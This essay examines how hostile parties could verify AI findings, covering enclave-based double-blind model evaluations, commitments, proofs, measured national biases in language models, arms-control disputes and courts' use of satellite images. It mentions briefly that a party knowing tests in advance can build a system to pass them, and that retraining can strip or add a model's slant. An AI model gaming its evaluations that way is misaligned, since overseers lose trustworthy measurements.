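In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Anthropic supplied a language model and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset. Each also supplied a mock version with the same format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real model or data. Both organisations read, approved and signed the code, then sent the model and the data over encrypted channels into an enclave on an Nvidia chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the model on the data, sent the result to the researcher who had proposed the test, and shut down.

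Each party could confirm which code would run, review a shared log of events, and check the enclave's software through attestation services operated by Nvidia and Microsoft. The procedure kept the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the institute and the dataset from Anthropic, but it left the model's architecture visible. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

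This demonstration used GPT-2, which anyone can download, and a public dataset as stand-ins for secrets, although Harack presents it as a run on private data from several organisations. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect anyone's actual confidential assets. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out when neither had much reason to cheat.

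A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI verification, had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how each side could also hide parts of its code. The hidden code may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

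The test fell short of that design. Running Gemini entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would run without inspection. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and obtain an identical fingerprint. Google also owned the model and operated the cloud, and its services both signed and verified the enclave's attestation report. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them. Partners who want to keep test questions out of a model's training data can accept that condition, but an army would hardly accept it for an enclave in its enemy's data centre.

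On neutral hardware, though, an enclave would suit the two armies well. The accusers would load their detector, and the accused army would load a hundred photographs the accusers had never seen, some showing guns and others only empty woodland. Both would approve a program that released only the detector's answers. The accused army would learn how often the detector reports howitzers in empty woods, without getting a copy to practise against. It would need to keep its photographs secret until the session because, as Harack points out, a party that knows the tests in advance can prepare a system that passes them and defeats their purpose. The accusers would want to limit the number of photographs, because the accused army could otherwise use the session to find camouflage that works.

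### A facility that both sides control

Harack thinks today's enclaves are good enough for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. For such cases, he proposes combining cryptographic commitments with a data centre that both sides oversee.

A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but if anyone later substitutes a different file, even one with a single altered pixel, the string will no longer match. The accusing army would publish a commitment to its detector when the withdrawal began, and one to each satellite image as it arrived. After making an accusation, it would bring the files to a building that both armies guard, with computers that both have examined. If the files matched the commitments, the accused army would know that its enemy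 had not changed the detector or images since committing to them. The computers would rerun the analysis, release the result and erase everything else. The accused army could also demand results for every image with a published commitment, so that the accuser could not publish one false alarm and withhold forty-nine clean results.

Human inspectors could do some of this work, as they have under arms treaties. But Harack notes that people remember what they see, whereas programmers can write code that keeps only the agreed result.

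States would still have to build such a facility. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what runs in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that small, jointly secured clusters still have to be built, and that researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

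The measures in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Running a howitzer detector on a few hundred images might need only one server. The armies could buy several ordinary machines in a third country and choose one at random, so that neither had much chance to tamper with it first. Scher and Thiergart argue more broadly that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The armies would still depend on the chip's manufacturer, but if the manufacturer did not know which machine they would pick, it could cheat only by corrupting a whole product line.

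### Proof that the agreed model ran

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need to trust the chip. The accusing army would again publish a commitment to its detector in advance. When it analysed the image, it would generate a mathematical proof that the committed detector outputs "six howitzers" for that image. The accused army could check the proof on its own computers without ever seeing the detector. A false claim would have a negligible chance of passing if certain calculations are as hard as cryptographers believe. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method suits a small detector much better than a large language model.

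Attestation is a less demanding substitute, but it requires both sides to trust the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine. The service publishes which versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) it has approved. If a signed record of this kind also covered the user's request, the accused army could check whether its accusers had asked the model to "find the howitzers".

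### A proof that anyone can run

All these methods show that a particular program produced an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. In mathematics, a stronger check is possible. A *proof checker* is a program that tests every step of a formally written proof against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the premises, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

One famous prize problem in mathematics requires a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. If an AI company offers a machine-checked proof of this, a physicist who distrusts the company does not have to take its word for any step.

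People must still agree that the formal statement means what its authors claim. If one of its definitions did not match what physicists mean by the theory, the checker would still pass the proof, but the proof would establish something else. Readers also need to know how much of the prize problem the statement covers. The problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which means that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. A proof of the first part does not settle the second, and someone who knew only that a proof had passed might think the whole problem was solved.

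The armies could use a proof checker to confirm that the enclave's program never sends the image out, or that a set of coordinates lies inside the zone. But it could not confirm that a howitzer stands under the trees, because nobody can write a formal definition of how a howitzer looks from orbit through leaves.

### Where the checks stop

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, the accused army would know only that the agreed program had run on the agreed file. It still would not know whether the image was genuine, because a commitment to a forged image matches the forgery exactly. Signed provenance records from the satellite might help with that.

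The army also would not know that the program was sound. If a detector mistakes felled logs for gun barrels, every faithful rerun will repeat the mistake. Testing the program on the army's secret photographs would expose a common error of this kind, but it may not reveal everything a builder has put into a model. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating AI models is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the problems of security and authenticity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that confirming compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the original worry. For example, the armies might verify a count of six howitzers and then disagree about whether a broken-down gun waiting for a tractor violates the agreement.

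Suppose the accused command puts the chance of rigging at 10%, made up of 6% for an overwritten answer and 4% for a forged image. An accusation from the earlier 95%/2% detector then raises the command's belief in a violation from 20% to 67%. Proof that the agreed program ran rules out an overwritten answer and raises that belief to 80%. Stronger proof of the computation cannot raise it further, because the remaining doubt depends on the image and the detector's error rate.

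### Whether models favour particular countries

An object detector that only marks guns has little room for political bias. Deciding whose guns they are and whether they constitute a violation leaves more room for it. An army might use a general language model to combine images with field reports and write up the finding. The accused side would then want to know whether a model built in its enemy's country is biased against it. Researchers repeatedly measured such biases in 2025 and 2026.

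The test closest to the armies' dispute swaps the names of the two sides. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a possible violation of international law against another, then swapped the countries and kept every other fact the same. They asked seven American, European and Chinese models to classify the act, rate its severity and defend each side. Another model scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each one treated the two versions. All seven were less even-handed with countries in conflict or tension than with fictional or uncontested ones, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The gap is modest. Rewording a prompt's opening sentence also changed the responses considerably, but swapping the countries changed them more. Some models refused a task or rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries.

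*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared two American and two Chinese models on 60 political issues. Each group wrote more favourably about its own country and more critically about the other. The language of the prompt mattered slightly more than the model's origin. When the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, the share of wholly favourable responses on China-related issues rose from 11% to 30% for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and from 7% to 17% for the American model Llama.

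Government censorship accounts for some of the Chinese results. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, tested nine models, most of them from 2023, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's 2025 model refused about 36% of the questions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, so a Chinese official might want to repeat the test.

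A model can favour one side in a dispute between countries other than its own. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested Korean, Chinese, Japanese and American models on disputes in East Asia. The Korean model consistently favoured Korea, whatever the language of the question, while the American one tended to favour Japan. So a model from a neutral country might still favour one of the hostile parties.

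However, a model's origin is an unreliable guide to its positions. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions, judging each text only on its content, and then placed them on the same scale as the countries that had voted. Among the Security Council's five permanent members, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini came closest to Russia in this century, and DeepSeek came closest to France. All four were farthest from the United States, where three of them were built. One reason may be that models learn from texts full of stated principles, and many resolutions express principles that governments praise in general but vote against in specific cases.

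The results look very different when a country's name is attached to a proposal. Chupilkin (*Geopolitical alignment*, 2026) asked the same four model families to rate two mundane technical policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. He changed only the country said to support them. The table gives the average approval out of 100, with and without a request for a short justification.

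| Model | US-backed | China-backed | Russia-backed | US-backed, with reasons | China-backed, with reasons | Russia-backed, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 66.6 | 63.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini | 85.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 | 85.0 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Each combination of policy and country had only ten runs, so small differences mean little. But the Chinese model treated the countries almost equally until it was asked for reasons, when it marked down both China and Russia. Asking for an explanation changed the verdict, even though most people would regard it as a safeguard.

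### Choosing models that both sides could accept

Supporters of mutual checking reply that the two armies should choose the model together, before any dispute arises. They could commit to one version of an openly published model and fix the prompt, its language and whether to ask for reasons. Each side could then test the model privately and reject it. They could also use Abboud and colleagues' method and run every report twice, the second time with the armies' names swapped, or remove the names altogether. If swapping the names changed the finding, neither side would have to accept it. This would address much of the measured slant, though an army's equipment or side of the river could still reveal its identity.

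A jointly chosen model could still come from either side's country. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model derived from it said the evidence showed such camps. Further training can evidently remove a slant, and presumably add one, so the armies would have to agree on the exact version. Scher and Thiergart go further and imagine an AI system that both sides trust to evaluate secret material and report only its conclusions, but they caution that this would require favourable developments in the technology.

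Another reply is to run several rival models. If the accused army's own model also finds six howitzers, the army can hardly blame its enemy's engineers for the result. Both sides would have to commit to their models in advance and release every answer. Otherwise, the accused army could run its model privately and disclose the result only if it was favorable.

Agreement between rivals' models is weaker evidence if the models were trained on the same material. Fortune (2026) describes research in which Claude and several GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, a sign that American models had been trained on Chinese propaganda. Image detectors can have similar overlaps in training data if their builders used the same public collections of military photographs.

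Suppose that two detectors each catch 95% of violations and raise a false alarm in 2% of empty zones, and that neither side has rigged anything. If their errors are independent, both flag one empty zone in 2,500, and a joint report has a likelihood ratio of about 2,250. If half of each detector's false alarms come from decoys that fool both, they both flag about one empty zone in a hundred, and the ratio falls to about 90, less than twice that of a single detector. The second detector would still do much to reduce suspicion of rigging.

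If the rivals disagree, the armies learn only that the image is hard to read, and people will have to look at it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests disagreement could be common on contested political questions. Of 17 models asked about Taiwan's sovereignty, 15 gave inconsistent answers in Chinese and English, so a panel might split differently depending on the language of the question.

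The last reply is to use simpler models that do one job. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) compared four small general language models with two that Muki and Owolabi had trained on 81,104 records of African conflict events. The models sorted reports from Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The specialised models classified 94% to 97% of reports correctly, while the best general model classified 79% correctly in Nigeria and 70% in Cameroon. Inserting phrases that cast doubt on an actor's legitimacy changed up to two thirds of the general models' classifications in Cameroon, but almost none of the specialised models'.

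Specialisation did not remove the bias between the parties to the conflict. In Nigeria, the models treated state forces' actions as legitimate 36.5% more often than those of other armed groups in identical tactical contexts. One of the specialised models started as Llama, one of the general models in the comparison. Extra training raised its accuracy in Nigeria from about 79% to 97%, so its gains came from the training data, not from a simpler design. The two armies would also have to agree on those data. A detector trained only on pictures of howitzers is easier to test than a language model, but someone has to label each picture, and an army that expects deception will want its own people to check the labels.

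## The view that hostile parties accept only the evidence that suits them

Sceptics about verification think that hostile governments usually deny damaging evidence even when their own experts have confirmed it, and that better evidence only changes the excuse. For example, the accused army's own people could check every label, rerun the detector and count the same six howitzers, and the army could still announce that it has no guns in the zone. Admitting to the guns might lead to a loss of land or foreign aid, or end a general's career, while denying them may do the army no harm.

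Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, finds this pattern in a century of agreements, starting with the naval treaties of the 1920s. In her account, the United States follows its treaties to the letter, while its adversaries use the treaties to limit American weapons and ignore them when they become inconvenient. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword, adds that Washington also avoids unwelcome evidence, because officials who want to protect the arms control process are reluctant to call out violations. Payne draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose paradox, as Bauer summarises it, is that states can achieve arms control only when they do not need it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls the hope that agreements can ease dangerous tensions naive. Because Dodge treats the United States as the party that keeps its word, her argument gives little basis for predicting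 how Washington would respond to a damaging finding against it.

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from exposure. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, returns to Iklé's 1961 article, which warned that a cheat plans how to escape the penalty as well as how to avoid detection. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the cheat risks very little if the injured side only restores the earlier military balance.

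The same reasoning applies to denial. Let *C* be an accused army's loss from admitting a violation, *D* its loss from a denial that fails, and *p* the chance that a denial fails because those who can punish the army do not believe it. If the army loses nothing from a successful denial, it expects to lose less by denying whenever *p* × *D* is less than *C*. A better detector raises only *p*. If *D* equals *C*, the army should deny unless failure is certain. If *D* is 1.5 times *C*, the army should admit the violation once *p* passes two thirds. If *D* is less than *C*, no evidence, however good, gives the army a reason to admit it.

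Daley wants verifiable limits on advanced AI but agrees with the sceptics that verification cannot make states want restraint. Daley adds that opponents of an agreement can exploit any doubt that verification leaves. During the test-ban debates, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but not how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject the ban. Daley expects the same tactic against an agreement to declare large AI training runs. Closer monitoring would reduce the doubt, but it would also expose more secrets, so the monitored state would resist it. A state that expected its lead in AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

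The history of treaties fits the view that politics matters more than instruments. A 1985 book from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that technical problems stay solved once engineers solve them, whereas détente can turn into confrontation almost overnight. AMC Insights (2026) counts no new agreements with verified compliance in the 2000s, and notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But the lack of new agreements does not show how governments respond to good evidence once an agreement exists, which is better judged from actual disputes.

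### The American case against Iraq

On 5 February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to convince the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes from inspectors. The transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003), includes his slides. One showed 15 munitions bunkers at Taji, four of which he identified as active chemical stores. His proof was that a security post and a truck, which he called a decontamination vehicle, stood beside one of the four. In a second image, from 22 December, the truck had gone and UN inspectors were arriving. Powell took this as a sign that Iraq had cleaned up the site, and he suspected somebody had tipped Iraq off.

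He also showed a site at al-Musayyib where cargo vehicles and another decontamination vehicle had appeared in May 2002. By July, bulldozers had scraped away the topsoil, which he saw as an attempt to remove traces of chemical weapons. He played intercepted conversations too. In one, an officer worried about a "modified vehicle" and said "We evacuated everything." In another, a commander ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from wireless instructions.

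Powell told the Council that the photographs were hard for the average person to interpret, and "hard for me", so his listeners had to trust analysts they could not question. The UN's chief weapons inspector answered nine days later in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003). He pointed out that the two images of the munitions depot were several weeks apart, and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. His teams had made more than 400 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance. They had found a few empty chemical munitions but no banned weapons, though Iraq had still not accounted for many it once had.

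Iraq's formal reply challenged each kind of evidence differently. Sabri and Aldouri (2003), in *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, said any amateur could have fabricated the intercepts. They conceded a photograph of a missile site was genuine, but said it showed work on a permitted missile with a range of 70 kilometres. They also asked why Washington had not given its information to the inspectors, who could have checked it on the spot.

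After the American-led invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that production had resumed, although Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart it once sanctions ended. The US imagery agency re-examined al-Musayyib, using interviews with the site's former commanders, and decided that the pictures showed ordinary maintenance and supply work; scraped topsoil could also be routine.

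The analysts had relied heavily on a distinctive tanker truck that had accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s but could also have carried water or fought fires. They inferred chemical shipments from the truck's presence, a growing stockpile from the number of shipments, and renewed production from the stockpile. They also thought the traffic had increased from March 2002, but that was when American satellites began photographing suspect sites much more often. An AI detector could make both mistakes. If its developers trained it on images of chemical depots from the 1980s, it might learn to look for the truck, and if they then ran it on twice as many pictures, it would probably find about twice as many trucks.

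Iraq's denial that it had stockpiles was convenient but also true. If guilty and innocent governments would both deny having weapons, an observer learns nothing from a denial. The American response to the inspections fits the sceptical view better. Powell took the truck's presence as a sign of chemical weapons and its absence as a sign of concealment, so hundreds of inspections that found no weapons could hardly count against his claim.

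Ifft concludes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that after Iraq, most of the world would believe a respected international body over any single country. Iraq is the best-known reason for such doubts, but many governments had them already. Roberts recounts that the Reagan administration failed to persuade allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and that the Clinton administration failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan was making weapons. A government that asks others to believe an AI output about an image they cannot read for themselves is asking for the kind of trust that Powell sought in 2003 and only some of his audience gave.

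### Russia's 9M729 missile

Russia changed its story in the next major dispute, which concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States began raising concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides raised concerns at a meeting of the treaty's commission in November 2016 but made no progress.

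The United States disclosed its evidence in stages, much of it only to Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what the United States had told Russia by then: Russia's internal name for the launcher's chassis, the companies involved, and the missile's test history, including coordinates. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that an American official publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017. Russia's foreign ministry denied any violation and condemned the ultimatums.

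A year later, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats explained how he thought Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty allowed tests of longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if the state meant to base them elsewhere, for instance on ships. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

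Coats described these flights without publishing the tracking data behind them. He said Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Moscow, in turn, accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. Both suspicions were reasonable, since the data that could settle the dispute over the missile's range would also reveal what American sensors could detect and how the missile performed.

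According to Coats, Russia acknowledged the missile only after Washington had published its name, and then claimed that its range was legal. A sceptic would see this as a changed excuse, but it was also a concession, because the two governments now disagreed about the missile's range rather than its existence. Russia did not help to settle that disagreement. In a later compliance report, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, the United States complained that Moscow had never explained the fixed-launcher tests. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and what it said was the missile's canister, and gave the range as 480 kilometres. American officials dismissed the display because nobody can measure a missile's range without seeing it fly.

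By then Washington had given Russia 60 days to get rid of the missile or its launcher, or to verifiably shorten the missile's range, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018). Russia did none of these, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Coats had said that Russia probably wanted to be free of the treaty anyway. If he was right, Moscow was content to accept the threatened penalty, and even perfect evidence would not have made a confession worthwhile.

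### Evidence meant for third parties

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that accusers are often trying to persuade someone other than the accused. Powell, for example, was not trying to persuade Saddam Hussein. An army that accuses its enemy may likewise gain most by convincing the governments that sell the enemy ammunition, because they determine the consequences if the enemy's denial fails.

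Third parties responded differently to the two American cases. The United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003) records that several Council members answered Powell by asking for more time for inspections, and that France, an American ally, proposed strengthening them. Cirincione (2003), in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, wrote that most nations had heard no new evidence of an urgent danger. But in NATO's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the alliance's foreign ministers, including France's, concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Allies evidently do not endorse whatever Washington shows them. The evidence may not fully explain the difference, though, because Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and European governments had become readier to believe accusations against it.

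Third parties can also have reasons to ignore a violation. Roberts notes that allies may find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Distant states also lose interest. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian ones did little about Iraq's. Iklé thought world opinion was weak partly because "memory is so short". An accuser is therefore more likely to win support if third parties have committed themselves beforehand. Daley proposes that states agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

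Third parties do not have to trust the accuser's analysts either. Ifft suggests that governments use secret information to direct international inspectors to a suspicious place without revealing how they obtained it. Blix described a tip from an intelligence agency that led his inspectors to a private house containing documents on uranium enrichment. The accusing army could use its detector in the same way. If monitors walked to the trees and photographed six howitzers, nobody would need to believe the AI output, and the accusers could keep their satellite's capabilities secret. This works only if the monitors can arrive before the howitzers are moved.

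### What would count against the sceptics

A sceptic can dismiss almost any admission by saying that relations had already improved. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the Soviet Union broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, then corrected the violation. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989, as the Cold War was ending, so Gray could have said that relations had improved first. A fair test needs cases in which the two sides were still hostile, accepting the finding would have hurt the losing side, and that side could have continued to deny it. If losing sides repeatedly conceded or changed their behaviour under those conditions, the claim that hostile parties accept only the evidence that suits them would be false.

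Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile comes close to being a counterexample. In the briefing where he questioned Powell's images, Blix reported that experts from several countries, using data Iraq had supplied, had unanimously found that the missile could exceed its 150-kilometre limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles two weeks later, although it badly needed weapons. But an invasion force was gathering nearby, which made refusal very risky, so it is unclear how much the evidence, rather than the threat, influenced Iraq's decision.

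Comparing disputes with similar stakes would help to show whether the quality of evidence matters even between enemies. It would matter if losing sides conceded more often when they could check the evidence themselves, but the sceptics would be right if concessions depended only on the expected penalty. The comparison should include Russia's rejection of the findings on flight MH17, the airliner destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, as well as disputes that attracted far less attention. Ifft reports that the commissions set up under US–Soviet arms treaties met in secret and were generally effective, and that the START commission issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements. Governments usually publicise an accusation after private talks have failed, so a count based on public disputes will probably exaggerate how often the accused refuse to give way.

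## Why courts came to rely on aerial and satellite images

In 2001, a court used American aerial photographs to help convict a Bosnian Serb general, although Colin Powell's satellite images left much of the Security Council unconvinced two years later. Evidence from *remote sensing* (observation from aircraft and satellites) has since become familiar in international trials. Kwok writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the tribunals for Cambodia and the former Yugoslavia have all used it, and that parties have seldom challenged its admissibility.

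Judges may have come to trust these images because the technique is sound. If so, a party offering an AI output would have to show that the system's method works, as draft Rule 707 would require. But judges may instead have trusted both the people who explained the images and the physical evidence that matched them. In that case, a judge could accept an AI output while knowing little about the system, as long as someone had checked the finding by other means.

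### The graves at Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the United Nations had declared a safe area, and executed thousands of Bosnian Muslim men. They buried the bodies in mass graves, then dug up many of the graves that autumn and moved the remains to more remote places. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried General Radislav Krstić, chief of staff and then commander of the army corps responsible for the area. The ICTY's 2001 judgment, *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic*, describes how aerial images helped prove the reburials.

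At a dam near Petkovci, the images showed that somebody had disturbed the earth between 5 and 27 July, and again between 7 and 27 September. At Liplje 2, another site, a new pit appeared between 7 September and 2 October. The images alone could not rule out ordinary digging, but two men who had survived the shooting at the dam had seen loaders collecting bodies the next morning. In 1998, investigators opened the grave at the dam and found the remains of at least 43 people, which an excavator had torn apart. Liplje 2 held at least 191 people, and the pit still had tooth marks from a loader's bucket. Forensic tests linked the two graves.

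Investigators had even more to compare at Orahovac, where soil, pollen, shell cases and blindfolds connected the original graves with three later ones. At the school where soldiers had held the prisoners, investigators found strips of cloth that they could not distinguish from blindfolds in one of the graves.

The images mattered mainly because they supplied dates. Soil and pollen could show that somebody had moved the remains, and the images showed that this happened about two months after the killings. The judges reasoned that an army would not have needed such extreme measures if most of the dead had fallen in battle, so they took the reburials as a campaign to hide executions. The graves also made forgery an implausible explanation for the images, because a forger who added fresh earth to a photograph of Liplje 2 could not have put the 191 bodies in the ground there.

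The images did not show who was responsible. In the Cerska valley, they showed disturbed earth where investigators later recovered 150 bodies and 48 wire ligatures, yet the judges could not conclude that Krstić's corps had taken part. At Branjevo farm, photographs from 17 July showed bodies in a field and an excavator digging. There the prosecution also had testimony from a soldier who had joined in the shooting, and vehicle records from one of the corps's brigades that placed a loader at the farm for eight and a half hours that day. The judges found that the brigade's equipment was used in burying the victims.

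Krstić himself did not contest the exhumation evidence that the mass graves existed and held victims from Srebrenica. His forensic expert argued that some of the dead had been killed in combat and criticised how the prosecution had determined causes of death, but accepted that the exhumation teams were skilled and honest. Accepting this evidence did little to harm Krstić's defence, since the trial was mainly about his own role in the killings. His lawyers fought much harder over radio conversations that the Bosnian army had intercepted. Enemy soldiers had transcribed these conversations, and the prosecution used the transcripts to connect Krstić and his officers to the crimes.

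### Erased dates and undisclosed methods

Defence lawyers attacked the images in the later trial of Vujadin Popović and other officers. In February 2008, according to the ICTY transcript, the lawyer John Ostojic said that a military analyst had told the court nobody could alter the images, but that an investigator, Jean-René Ruez, had admitted removing dates from some of them. He added that the United States, which had supplied the images, had shown others to the Security Council as proof of weapons that nobody ever found. He gave the year as 1998, but apparently meant Powell's presentation. He argued that the same image could mean different things to different parties.

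The prosecutor offered the judges an original with its American markings to compare with the disputed version. He then turned to an image of a truck outside a hall in Pilica. The truck's driver had just testified that he parked at an angle to the door on 17 July 1995 and drove away with a load of bodies, and a vehicle log recorded his trips. The court could learn the truck's purpose from its driver, whereas Powell's analysts had to infer a truck's purpose from where it stood.

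The next day, the judges held that the objections concerned the weight of the images and admitted them all, according to the transcript, ICTY (2008). The final judgment, in 2010, found that the images still had weight despite the erased dates, particularly given the extensive expert evidence. The Leiden Guidelines' *Aerial and Satellite Images*, a set of working rules drawn from international judgments, cites this finding as authority that technical errors and missing data need not weaken an image if witnesses or experts support it.

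In the trial of another Bosnian Serb general, Zdravko Tolimir, the judges knew even less about the images. They had no evidence about where the images came from, how they were made or edited, or whether the prosecution had received them in their original form. The tribunal's Rule 70 allowed governments to give prosecutors information in confidence. The 2012 judgment still treated the images as credible because expert reports identified the places and people in them.

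*Tolimir* suggests that courts can accept images without first testing the technique. Nobody had described the process to the judges, so they could not have validated it. But everybody in the courtroom already knew that a camera can photograph a field, and nobody needed an error rate to believe it. There is no such common knowledge about what an AI detector can do. If the accusing army cited *Tolimir* to keep its detector secret, the accused could reply that the judges had excused secrecy about how a picture was made, not about how the detector got from the picture to "six howitzers".

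### Late images and other working rules

Images proved much less in the ICC's trial of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander convicted in 2019. Some of the prosecution's satellite images dated from more than a month after an attack, and a witness acknowledged that the scene could have changed in the meantime. The judges said such images were "of limited use" for showing whether and how the attack had destroyed anything. They could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that the attack had caused what one image showed.

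The Srebrenica images had long gaps too, of about three weeks. But the prosecution had images from before and after each change, which fixed the earliest and latest dates for the digging, and survivors could often name the day. A single image from after the change gives only the latest date. If the accusing army photographs howitzers a month after the withdrawal deadline, the picture cannot show that they stayed behind, since a crew could have towed them back the previous night.

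The Leiden Guidelines therefore advise that images should date from around the time of the events they are meant to show. They also allow images to corroborate witnesses, forensic findings and intercepted conversations. An expert may summarise forensic material when there is too much to present piece by piece. Poor authentication normally lowers an image's weight without making it inadmissible. Judges should treat an image as authentic and reliable if it has adequate support, such as a witness who explains why a date is missing or a forensic report on the place in the picture.

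These rules suit courts where professional judges decide both what to admit and how much it counts, because there is no jury to shield from weak evidence. But Kwok points out that in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese commander, the ICC held that judges may wait until the end of the trial to decide whether to admit an item if it looks authentic enough on its face. A defendant may therefore have to answer an image without knowing whether the judges will use it.

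The record of the criminal courts supports the permissive view, at least on whether judges will accept the images. But that approach depended on what investigators could find on the ground, and few other crimes leave evidence as durable as a mass grave. A tribunal might well admit an image of six howitzers with its coordinates removed, but once the guns had gone, it would have no bodies, pollen or shell cases to compare with the image.

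### When both states file images

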